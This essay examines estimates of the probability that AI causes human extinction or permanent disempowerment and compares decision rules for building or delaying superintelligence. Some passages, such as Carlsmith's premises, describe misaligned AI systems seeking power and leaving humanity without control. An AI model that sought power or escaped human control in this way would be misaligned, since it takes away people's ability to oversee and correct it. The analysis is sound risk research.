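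People who object to a dangerous AI might still accept a happy world of machines, so it is better to ask them about futures that supporters consider good. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about such futures, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Teslo contrasts the respondents with Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin told an interviewer that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people.

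Popular opinion bears on Shiller's conclusion because his principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. He thinks the last humans could be comfortable, with their artificial children for company. But people who don't regard machines as their children would lose a great deal if humanity ended, however comfortable they were. Popular opinion can't settle whether machine lives would be better than ours, and a majority can be prejudiced.

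## What is unknown about these outcomes and what the probability estimates measure

How good or bad a successor would be depends partly on values, but the likelihood of any of these futures should be a question of fact. Even so, published estimates of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity range from far below 1% to more than 75%, both because people disagree and because they have been answering different questions.

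### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires can measure its risk because it can predict roughly how many houses will burn next year, even without knowing which ones. Among the extinction risks people debate, asteroids come closest to being measurable in this way, because astronomers have counted craters and tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet within a century at about one in a million.

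Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI that is not aligned with human interests at one in ten. Both numbers are in the same table of his book, but the one for AI is not based on a count of past cases. It is his judgement under uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probability for each. A narrower example is whether an AI with unintended aims would leave people the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much such an AI would care about people, and there are no earlier superintelligences whose behaviour could settle the question.

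Under unawareness, some possible outcomes are missing from the list. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, describes two ways a person's awareness can grow. Someone may think of a possibility the list left out, or may notice that one item on it covers several different cases. Butler's 1863 letter provides an example of each. He could not have listed uploading, since there were no computers to upload anyone to. He also treated survival under the machines as a single comfortable outcome, which later writers have divided into several, some much less comfortable.

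Nobody can give a current example of unawareness, because naming the missing outcome would put it on the list. People can suspect that their list is incomplete and add an entry for "something else", but they have little to base its probability on. Finding out what belongs in that entry may also change the probabilities of the other outcomes by different proportions. For example, someone who learned in 1950 that a mind might run as software would have had a reason to consider machine successors more likely, but hardly any reason to revise the probability of a return to simple farming.

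### Aims, consciousness, speed and human responses

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what machines will aim at, whether they will be conscious, how fast they will improve, and how people will respond.

Developers can't reliably read an AI's aims from its internal workings or learn them by asking. Many researchers expected this to last. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), only 20% of AI researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices. The researchers also estimated how likely it was that some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power.

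Machines' aims show in their behaviour, so we may eventually learn them by observation, but we may never be able to learn whether machines are conscious that way. An estimate of the probability of extinction doesn't measure whether they are conscious either.

The faster change happens, the less time people would have to notice mistakes. Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

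Human responses are hard to forecast partly because forecasts can change them. If a warning leads to a treaty that works, the warning may later look mistaken. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) illustrates a smaller version of the problem. In its survey, which closed on 10 June, AI experts and experienced forecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the survey's definition because the models had already been released.

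People can still predict some things about the future despite these gaps. Bostrom argued that preparing for the future relies on prediction, because people can learn from experience only if the future resembles the past in some respect. He was replying to two scholars, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had called predictability "irrelevant" to such preparation. Predictability comes in degrees, so the future is somewhat predictable if people can rule out even one scenario. The distant future can also be easier to predict than the near future. For example, people may not know where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out but still know that she will have arrived after five hours.

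Some scenarios are nearly impossible in the short run. An AI that killed everyone this year would soon lose its electricity because nobody would be left to run the power grid. Nobody will upload the world's population by 2030, since researchers haven't yet emulated even a mouse brain. Setting these scenarios aside shortens the list of near-term outcomes but doesn't establish how likely the others are.

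### Two boxes, three boxes and eight rows

People who have no idea which outcome is most likely often give each the same probability. John Maynard Keynes called this the principle of indifference in 1921 and showed that it leads to contradictions when people can divide the possibilities in more than one way.

Suppose one person divides the future into two outcomes, humans going extinct or not, and gives them equal odds. Extinction then has a probability of 1/2. Another person with the same information gives equal odds to the three most discussed outcomes: extinction, merger with machines, and the spread of machines into space. Extinction now has a probability of 1/3. The second list is also flawed because its outcomes overlap.

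The table of eight combinations near the beginning avoids that overlap but still has the same problem. If all eight rows are equally likely, the probability that biological humans disappear is 1/2, because they are gone in four rows. The probability that no humans of any kind remain, whether biological, altered or uploaded, is 1/4, because that happens in only two rows. Either could be what someone means by the end of humanity. Splitting each of the four rows where biological humans survive according to whether they hold power would make twelve rows and lower the first probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

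Equal odds are reasonable for a die because its faces are alike and people have watched many dice land, but nothing makes the eight rows alike. Giving the rows equal odds also assumes that the answers to the three questions are unconnected, but machines that spread through space for their own purposes might well make human survival less likely.

The same probability can come from ignorance or from knowledge, and a reader who sees only the published number can't tell which. For example, a person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and a person who has never seen it may both give heads a probability of 1/2. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate, but should make the second suspect that the coin is biased.

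### What AI researchers answered

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. They were 15% of the people invited, which is a normal response rate for a large survey of experts, but the results could be misleading if people who worry about AI were more likely to respond.

In one question, participants assumed that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. Most participants (64%) gave some probability to both extremes.

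Grace and colleagues also gave many participants one of three more direct questions. The first asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The second asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The third was like the first but covered only the next 100 years, and the median was 5%.

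These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and fairly large, so a likelier explanation than differences between the groups is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

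Wording affected other estimates more. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they saw the odds of other unlikely events.

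The survey's 5% covers extinction and severe permanent disempowerment together, so it is wrong to report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. A respondent who was sure that nobody would die, but expected machines to take all power from humanity forever, could reasonably have answered 90%. Nobody can tell from the survey how much of the 5% belongs to each outcome.

The surveys are useful for tracking opinion over time. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The medians for the first two direct questions were the same in 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between. This stability doesn't show whether the opinions are accurate.

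### What forecasters answered

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction separately. From June to October 2022, it brought together experts on dangers such as nuclear war and AI, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The participants discussed their reasons in teams for months and could win prizes for persuading others, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

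The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so the pleasant reserve with five hundred people would count as extinction even though *Homo sapiens* would still exist. The definition does not cover a future in which eight billion people are alive but have no influence over anything.

The institute's later panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, about 800 million at today's population. The median expert gave a 2% chance of AI causing one by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Quoting the 10% without mentioning rapid progress overstates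 how worried the experts were.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Another method is to break the argument into premises and multiply their probabilities, as with the six premises for extinction earlier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true, and set 2070 as the limit:

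1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and outperforms people at important tasks (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building an aligned version is much harder than building a misaligned one that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power (40%).
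6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see which premises two people disagree about, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Lowering every premise's probability by ten percentage points gives a product of 1.6%, while raising each by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Few people could say with confidence which of these three sets of probabilities is right.

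Among the researchers who reviewed the report, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002% and Nate Soares of MIRI put it at more than 77%. Soares objected that multiplying the probabilities of several premises makes disaster look unlikely because all of them have to hold. Listing everything that must go right for humanity to keep control could make safety look unlikely in the same way. His objection is fair and applies to both lists, because multiplication gives a sensible answer only if people don't underestimate the probability of each premise or overlook other routes to the same outcome.

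### Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano

The numbers that reached the most people in September 2026 were personal estimates, such as Hubinger's more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about future AI without proper safeguards. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

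In the same week, Paul Christiano warned of a different outcome, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People could permanently lose control and still survive, so the headline makes the warnings sound more alike than they were.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, and takes it for an expert estimate. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. He is right that Hubinger's job gives him knowledge of AI but not a tested ability to forecast extinction. But leaving out the number would make the judgement vaguer and no better founded.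 For example, Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%.

The table applies two test cases to these estimates. In the first, all humans live comfortably but have permanently lost power. In the second, AI kills 95% of humanity and the survivors rebuild.

| Estimate | Period | Result | Counts comfortable, powerless humans? | Counts 95% dead, then recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues (first direct question) | No limit | 5% | Yes, if the loss is severe enough | No |
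| Tournament experts, all causes | By 2100 | 6% | No | No |
| Tournament superforecasters, all causes | By 2100 | 1% | No | No |
| Panel experts, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | By 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress | No | Yes, if the deaths come within five years |
| Carlsmith | By 2070 | 5%, later above 10% | Yes | No |
| Hubinger | Ten years | Above 10% | No | No |
| Nanda | Not stated | At least 10% | No | No |

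Hubinger's estimate and Carlsmith's later one are both "above 10%", but Hubinger's is much more alarming because it covers a far shorter period and counts only outcomes in which everyone dies. Most of these definitions also leave it unclear whether a world in which everyone had uploaded their minds would count as extinction.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Nobody can check a prediction of extinction in time to use the result, so researchers test the people who make such predictions on questions that resolve sooner. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

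Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The AI researchers in Grace's survey were further off. In the December 2024 wave, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, came in September 2026.

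The tournament shows the same pattern. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

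Forecasts over shorter periods were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and almost 13 too low for a test of simple computer use. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario "AI 2027", and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

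All these results are about what AI can do, but extinction also depends on how AI affects the world. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster could therefore have been wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that the world changes slowly.

The most accurate forecasters disagree about extinction, so others can't simply adopt their view. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show whose estimate of extinction to prefer.

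The underestimates still matter for risk, because forecasters think faster progress is more dangerous. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose, for simplicity, that only these two scenarios were possible. Someone who accepted the experts' figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the events of 2026 persuaded that person to raise the chance of rapid progress to 70%, their estimate would rise to 7.6%.

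### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people's reasons instead of their probability estimates. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI from *Lex Fridman Podcast* episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, using the models to look for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after people had settled the others.

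| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disagreements about definitions account for the small remainder. Guests talked a great deal about present facts but disagreed about them much less than that would suggest. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but differ on how AI will develop and whether it can be controlled. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems can restrain bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argues that there will be no second chance after a failure.

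Koçak and colleagues think disputes about causes and forecasts are easier to resolve than disputes about values, because research and later events can provide evidence about them. For example, people can check LeCun's expectation of gradual progress year by year, but the claim that a failure would be irreversible is harder to test because the decisive test would be the failure itself.

The study also lists seven kinds of optimistic argument and six kinds of pessimistic argument about whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument, made by five speakers, is that AI could protect people from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic one, made by six, is that AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species.

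Some entries on opposite sides predict nearly the same thing. Four speakers gave the optimistic argument that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans die. Two gave the pessimistic argument that machines will outlast humans because humans are too fragile. These speakers seem to differ mainly in how they feel about such a future. Values may therefore matter more to the debate about replacement than 11.1% suggests, especially since the models had to infer more than 40% of the speakers' value judgements. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts, after opposing experts had talked for months. But that project was about the size of the risk, and people can agree that extinction is terrible while disagreeing about whether replacement by uploads or machine heirs would count as extinction.

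Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of any group, and the percentages describe the arguments they chose to make in public. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the models summarised the speakers fairly.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Two guests in the catalogue rejected probabilities of doom altogether, arguing that a valid estimate would need earlier cases and a known mechanism. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

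Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none, and loose comparisons can give almost any answer. Extinctions of animals that met a more intelligent species suggest a high risk, while the history of inventions suggests a low one. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement. They accept that some people forecast elections and wars well, but argue that this skill may not carry over to events that are rare or have never happened. A forecaster who said 1% whenever the true chance was one in a million would lose almost no points in an ordinary forecasting contest.

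Waiting until 2100 would not solve the problem. If humanity were extinct by then, no one would be left to compare the forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of being alive in 2100 and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept even if they disagree, and that an unverifiable guess is not such a reason.

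In an essay from earlier in 2024, Scott Alexander had defended giving probabilities for events that happen only once. He argued that they express confidence more exactly than words like "unlikely" do, and that people who forecast this way can show good results. Governments sometimes act on such numbers. In 2011, American officials gave estimates between about 40% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. President Obama treated the question as roughly a coin toss and ordered the raid. But those officials had experience with similar intelligence questions, and they learned the answer within hours. Alexander's defence works well for familiar kinds of question, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of those.

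A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is treating the danger as small enough to accept, even if nobody states a probability. The political argument also applies to people whom a company exposes to a possible catastrophe. They can demand reasons too, and the fact that nobody can calculate the probability is a poor reason to give them.

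Narayanan and Kapoor are right about any policy that depends on the exact figure. Suppose a measure were worthwhile only if the chance of extinction from AI exceeded 2%. The tournament's AI experts, who estimated 3%, would favour it, while its superforecasters, who estimated 0.38%, would reject it, and nobody could show which group was right. Comparisons between estimates made by the same people are more reliable. A panel member who exaggerates the danger under slow progress probably exaggerates it under rapid progress too, so the finding that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely may be roughly right even if both 2% and 10% are badly wrong. The finding would still mislead a government if the whole panel shared a mistaken idea of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

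## Deciding about a risk when the outcomes are unknown

Nobody can show which estimate of the risk from AI is right. Some people conclude from this uncertainty that there is no need to worry, while others conclude that AI companies must stop.

The economist Tyler Cowen came close to the relaxed conclusion in 2023, when he argued that every particular story about AI's long-run effects, including extinction, is a distant possibility and that "we should take the plunge". Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Alexander put the risk of existential catastrophe at 33%, so he too thought AI would probably turn out fine, but he said the argument would be bad even if it did. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, also discusses the habit of treating "we don't know" as permission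 to carry on as usual.

Not knowing the outcomes isn't enough to justify either being unworried or wanting to stop. Someone who isn't worried must also believe that new technologies usually turn out harmless, or that people could repair the damage afterwards. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls that Keynes thought people cope with uncertainty by trusting the present as a guide to the future more than experience justifies. Earlier inventions mostly turned out well, but none could outthink its makers. Someone who wants to stop must believe that stopping is safer than going on, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A halt might not be safer if it drove research into secret military laboratories.

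### Building now or waiting

Suppose a government can let companies build superintelligence now or delay it for ten years. Using invented numbers, say a good human future is worth 100 points and a world with nobody in it is worth 0. A future with machines and no humans is worth *v* points, and *v* depends on whether machines can have good lives. Delay improves the odds of a good human future but subtracts 10 points whatever happens, because people die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured.

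| | Good human future | Machines only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 70% chance of 100 | 20% chance of *v* | 10% chance of 0 |
| Delay | 90% chance of 90 | 5% chance of *v* − 10 | 5% chance of −10 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Building now has an expected value of 70 + 0.2*v*, and delaying has an expected value of 80 + 0.05*v*. Building now has the higher expected value only if 0.15*v* is more than 10, so *v* must be above about 67.

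Someone who thinks unconscious machines would inherit an empty world sets *v* at 0 and prefers to wait, by 80 points to 70. A successionist who sets *v* at 150 prefers to build, by 100 to 87.5. The two can agree on every probability in the table, so even a perfect forecast would not settle their disagreement. If the machines would mostly suffer, *v* would be negative and the case for waiting would be stronger.

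### What ten years would cost

The 10 points for lost time are as debatable as *v*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die of something, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

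Suppose a woman can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence, or 400 more with it if it doesn't kill her. If it has a 90% chance of killing her at once, her life expectancy is the same either way, because a tenth of 400 is 40. Calculations like this help explain why Bostrom finds that people alive now should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

But the government in the example is choosing whether superintelligence arrives now or in ten years. Roughly 7% of the people alive today will die in the next ten years. An average person's chance of living to see the good future is 70% if companies build now and 0.93 × 90%, or about 84%, if they wait. With these odds, waiting is better even for people who care only about those already alive. It stops being better for them if ten years of work would raise the chance of a good future to less than about 75%. Much therefore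 depends on how much each year of waiting improves safety, and Bostrom's models do include safety progress. According to Clark, Bostrom thinks a pause might make sense at the very end of development but would be risky.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he added that it left out the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk. A ten-year delay would matter very little to people who care equally about everyone who might live in the next billion years. If lost time didn't matter at all, building the machines would be the better choice only if *v* were above 133, meaning their future would have to be a third better than a good human one.

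### Choosing by the worst case

Some rules for deciding don't use probabilities. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, this rule leads to building now, even though it sounds cautious. Both options can end with nobody alive, and delay also lowers the score by 10 points, so the worst outcomes are 0 for building and −10 for delay. Delay halves the chance of that ending, but this doesn't affect the choice under maximin.

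Maximin leads to caution only when some option rules out the worst case. Suppose a permanent ban on superintelligence would guarantee an ordinary human future worth 60 points. Maximin would then select the ban, even though building it has an expected value of at least 70 if *v* isn't negative.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to say when such caution is reasonable, using conditions from John Rawls. Gardiner (2004) applies maximin only where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they can't accept. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a condition from his later work, that the threats must be realistic. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein quotes, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the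 odds, you should take the second option, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

Gardiner thought climate change arguably meets his conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. Superintelligence fits them less well, because most people would care about a cure for most diseases. A ban would give up that cure permanently. A ten-year delay would give up much less, but it guarantees nothing, so maximin gives no reason to choose it. A real ban wouldn't guarantee 60 points either, since someone might break it or start a nuclear war.

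In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to strong versions of the principle, which require regulation of an activity even without proof that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that such a principle "leads in no directions at all", because every course of action creates risks, including doing nothing. In the example, building and waiting could both end with nobody alive, so a ban on running that risk would forbid both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that most versions of the principle are weaker, and that the harms from regulating and not regulating are typically unequal. In the example, the risks are also unequal, at 5% and 10%. But a government that relies on this difference is using probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

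Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. In *‘We simply do not know’* he asks how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, we would choose the first option, giving up five points at the top to avoid losing one more at the bottom. That makes sense only if the one point matters enormously, such as the difference between life and death.

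He also warns that a society that spent whatever it took to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but very likely. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and can't prudently wait to learn more, and he includes AI among his examples. By his test, the worst case is a poor guide to choosing between building and waiting, because the two worst outcomes differ by only 10 points. The two best outcomes also differ by only 10 points, so the choice depends on how likely the outcomes are.

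Another rule, minimax regret, selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the outcome people get and the best they could have had by choosing differently. Some of its defenders prefer it to maximin because it counts missed benefits. Suppose that *v* is between 0 and 100, and that waiting could ruin a future that building would have saved, for example if a war breaks out during the delay. The worst regret from waiting is then 110 points, because people get −10 when they could have had 100. The worst regret from building is 90, so the rule selects building. If waiting could never make the final outcome worse, its worst regret would be only the 10 points for lost time, and the rule would select waiting. People who use this rule therefore have to find out whether a delay could itself cause a disaster.

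Rules that put catastrophe first also have a logical problem. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends proofs by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One version of the precautionary principle rules out whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and permits both if they are equally likely. Suppose there are two ways to organise a delay. Each carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, but one makes a good future more likely and a mediocre one less likely. That option is plainly better, but the principle still permits the other. A defender could let other considerations break the tie, but Stewart also has a proof against a version that doesn't cover ties.

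### Choosing without exact probabilities

People often know something about a risk but too little to give a single probability. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein describes a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie.

The same method simplifies the choice about superintelligence. If *v* is 0, a delay is worth losing 10 points for whenever it raises the chance of a good human future by more than 10 percentage points. The starting chance doesn't matter, so someone who thinks building now has a 30% chance of going well and someone who thinks it has an 85% chance can both support a delay, as long as they agree it would help enough.

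They may not agree about that. If estimates of the improvement run from 5 to 30 percentage points, delay is worthwhile on some estimates and not on others. One cautious response is to calculate each option's expected value under its least favourable probabilities and choose the option with the higher value. Suppose the chance of a good future is between 50% and 85% if companies build now, and between 70% and 95% if they wait. With *v* at 0, the lowest expected values are 50 for building and 60 for delay, so the government should wait. Unlike ordinary maximin, this rule takes into account that delay makes disaster less likely. But a single extreme pessimist on the panel could decide the result by widening a range.

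A government could also look for a precaution that sacrifices less. A delay that sacrificed only 3 points would be worthwhile on every estimate from 5 to 30. Protecting AI systems from theft and testing them before release may be robust precautions, since they would help in many futures and sacrifice little if the danger turned out to be small. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preparations for recovery have to begin before anything fails. Bostrom also recommends policies that are robust under many contingencies, but calls them only part of the solution because people may be able to avoid some traps only by foreseeing them.

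In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) thinks governments don't need special rules for uncertainty. He argues that people always choose as if they had probabilities, even if they refuse to state them. New Yorkers who say that nobody can put a number on tomorrow's risk of a subway attack still take the subway, so they must consider the risk negligible. Sunstein replies that one could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises. A government's decision may imply a 2% chance of extinction, but that doesn't make the number any better founded.

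### Keeping options open

If people delay building a superintelligence, they can still build it next year, but if they build it and lose control, they may be unable to regain it. Economists call the value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, option value.

Option value can reverse the result in the example. Suppose nobody knows whether machine lives would be good, so that *v* is equally likely to be 150 or 0. The average is 75, and building scores slightly higher than delay, at 85 points to 83.75. This calculation treats a good human future as final, but surviving humans could keep studying machine minds and create successors if those turned out to be worth 150. A good human future would then be worth 150 or 100 with equal probability, or 125 on average. The expected value of building rises to 102.5 and that of delay to 106.25, which makes delay the better choice.

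The result changes because humans could still decide to make way for machines, while machines that had replaced humans might be unwilling or unable to bring them back. This reasoning assumes that people would eventually learn whether machine lives are good and act on it. On that assumption, doubt about *v* is a reason to keep humanity alive, even for someone who thinks machines may well turn out to be better.

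Waiting has no such value if nobody uses the time. If the odds after ten years were still 70%, 20% and 10%, we would simply have lost 10 points by waiting. Waiting also wouldn't keep any options open if a rival country built superintelligence in the meantime. Some effects of waiting are themselves irreversible, such as the deaths that occur during the delay, and a worldwide surveillance system that enforced it might be hard to dismantle.

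William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), want to postpone permanent decisions more generally. They suggest that major treaties on the rights of digital beings or on resources in space should lapse unless countries renew them, and they propose a temporary ban on claiming those resources. People would give up far less under these measures than by delaying superintelligence, since few would lose much if nobody could own an asteroid for another twenty years.

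### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok" for people who want to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

In the example, following the rule means waiting. The chance of an OK outcome is 90% with delay and 70% without if a machine-only future counts as a catastrophe, and 95% and 90% if it counts as OK. People who disagree about *v* can therefore agree on what to do. But if *v* is 100, building has the higher expected value, by 90 points to 85, and the rule still leads to waiting because it does not count the value lost through delay. Bostrom argues that this loss can be ignored because a few years matter very little compared with the whole future that a catastrophe would destroy.

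MacAskill and Assadi object that the rule also treats all OK outcomes as equally good. In their example, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If an ordinary future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because it makes survival more likely.

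They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if people avoid it, and the subscripts mean without the action (0) and with it (1). Catastrophe is worth zero. For the world government, the first part is a gain of 1 point and the second is a loss of 5, for a net loss of 4.

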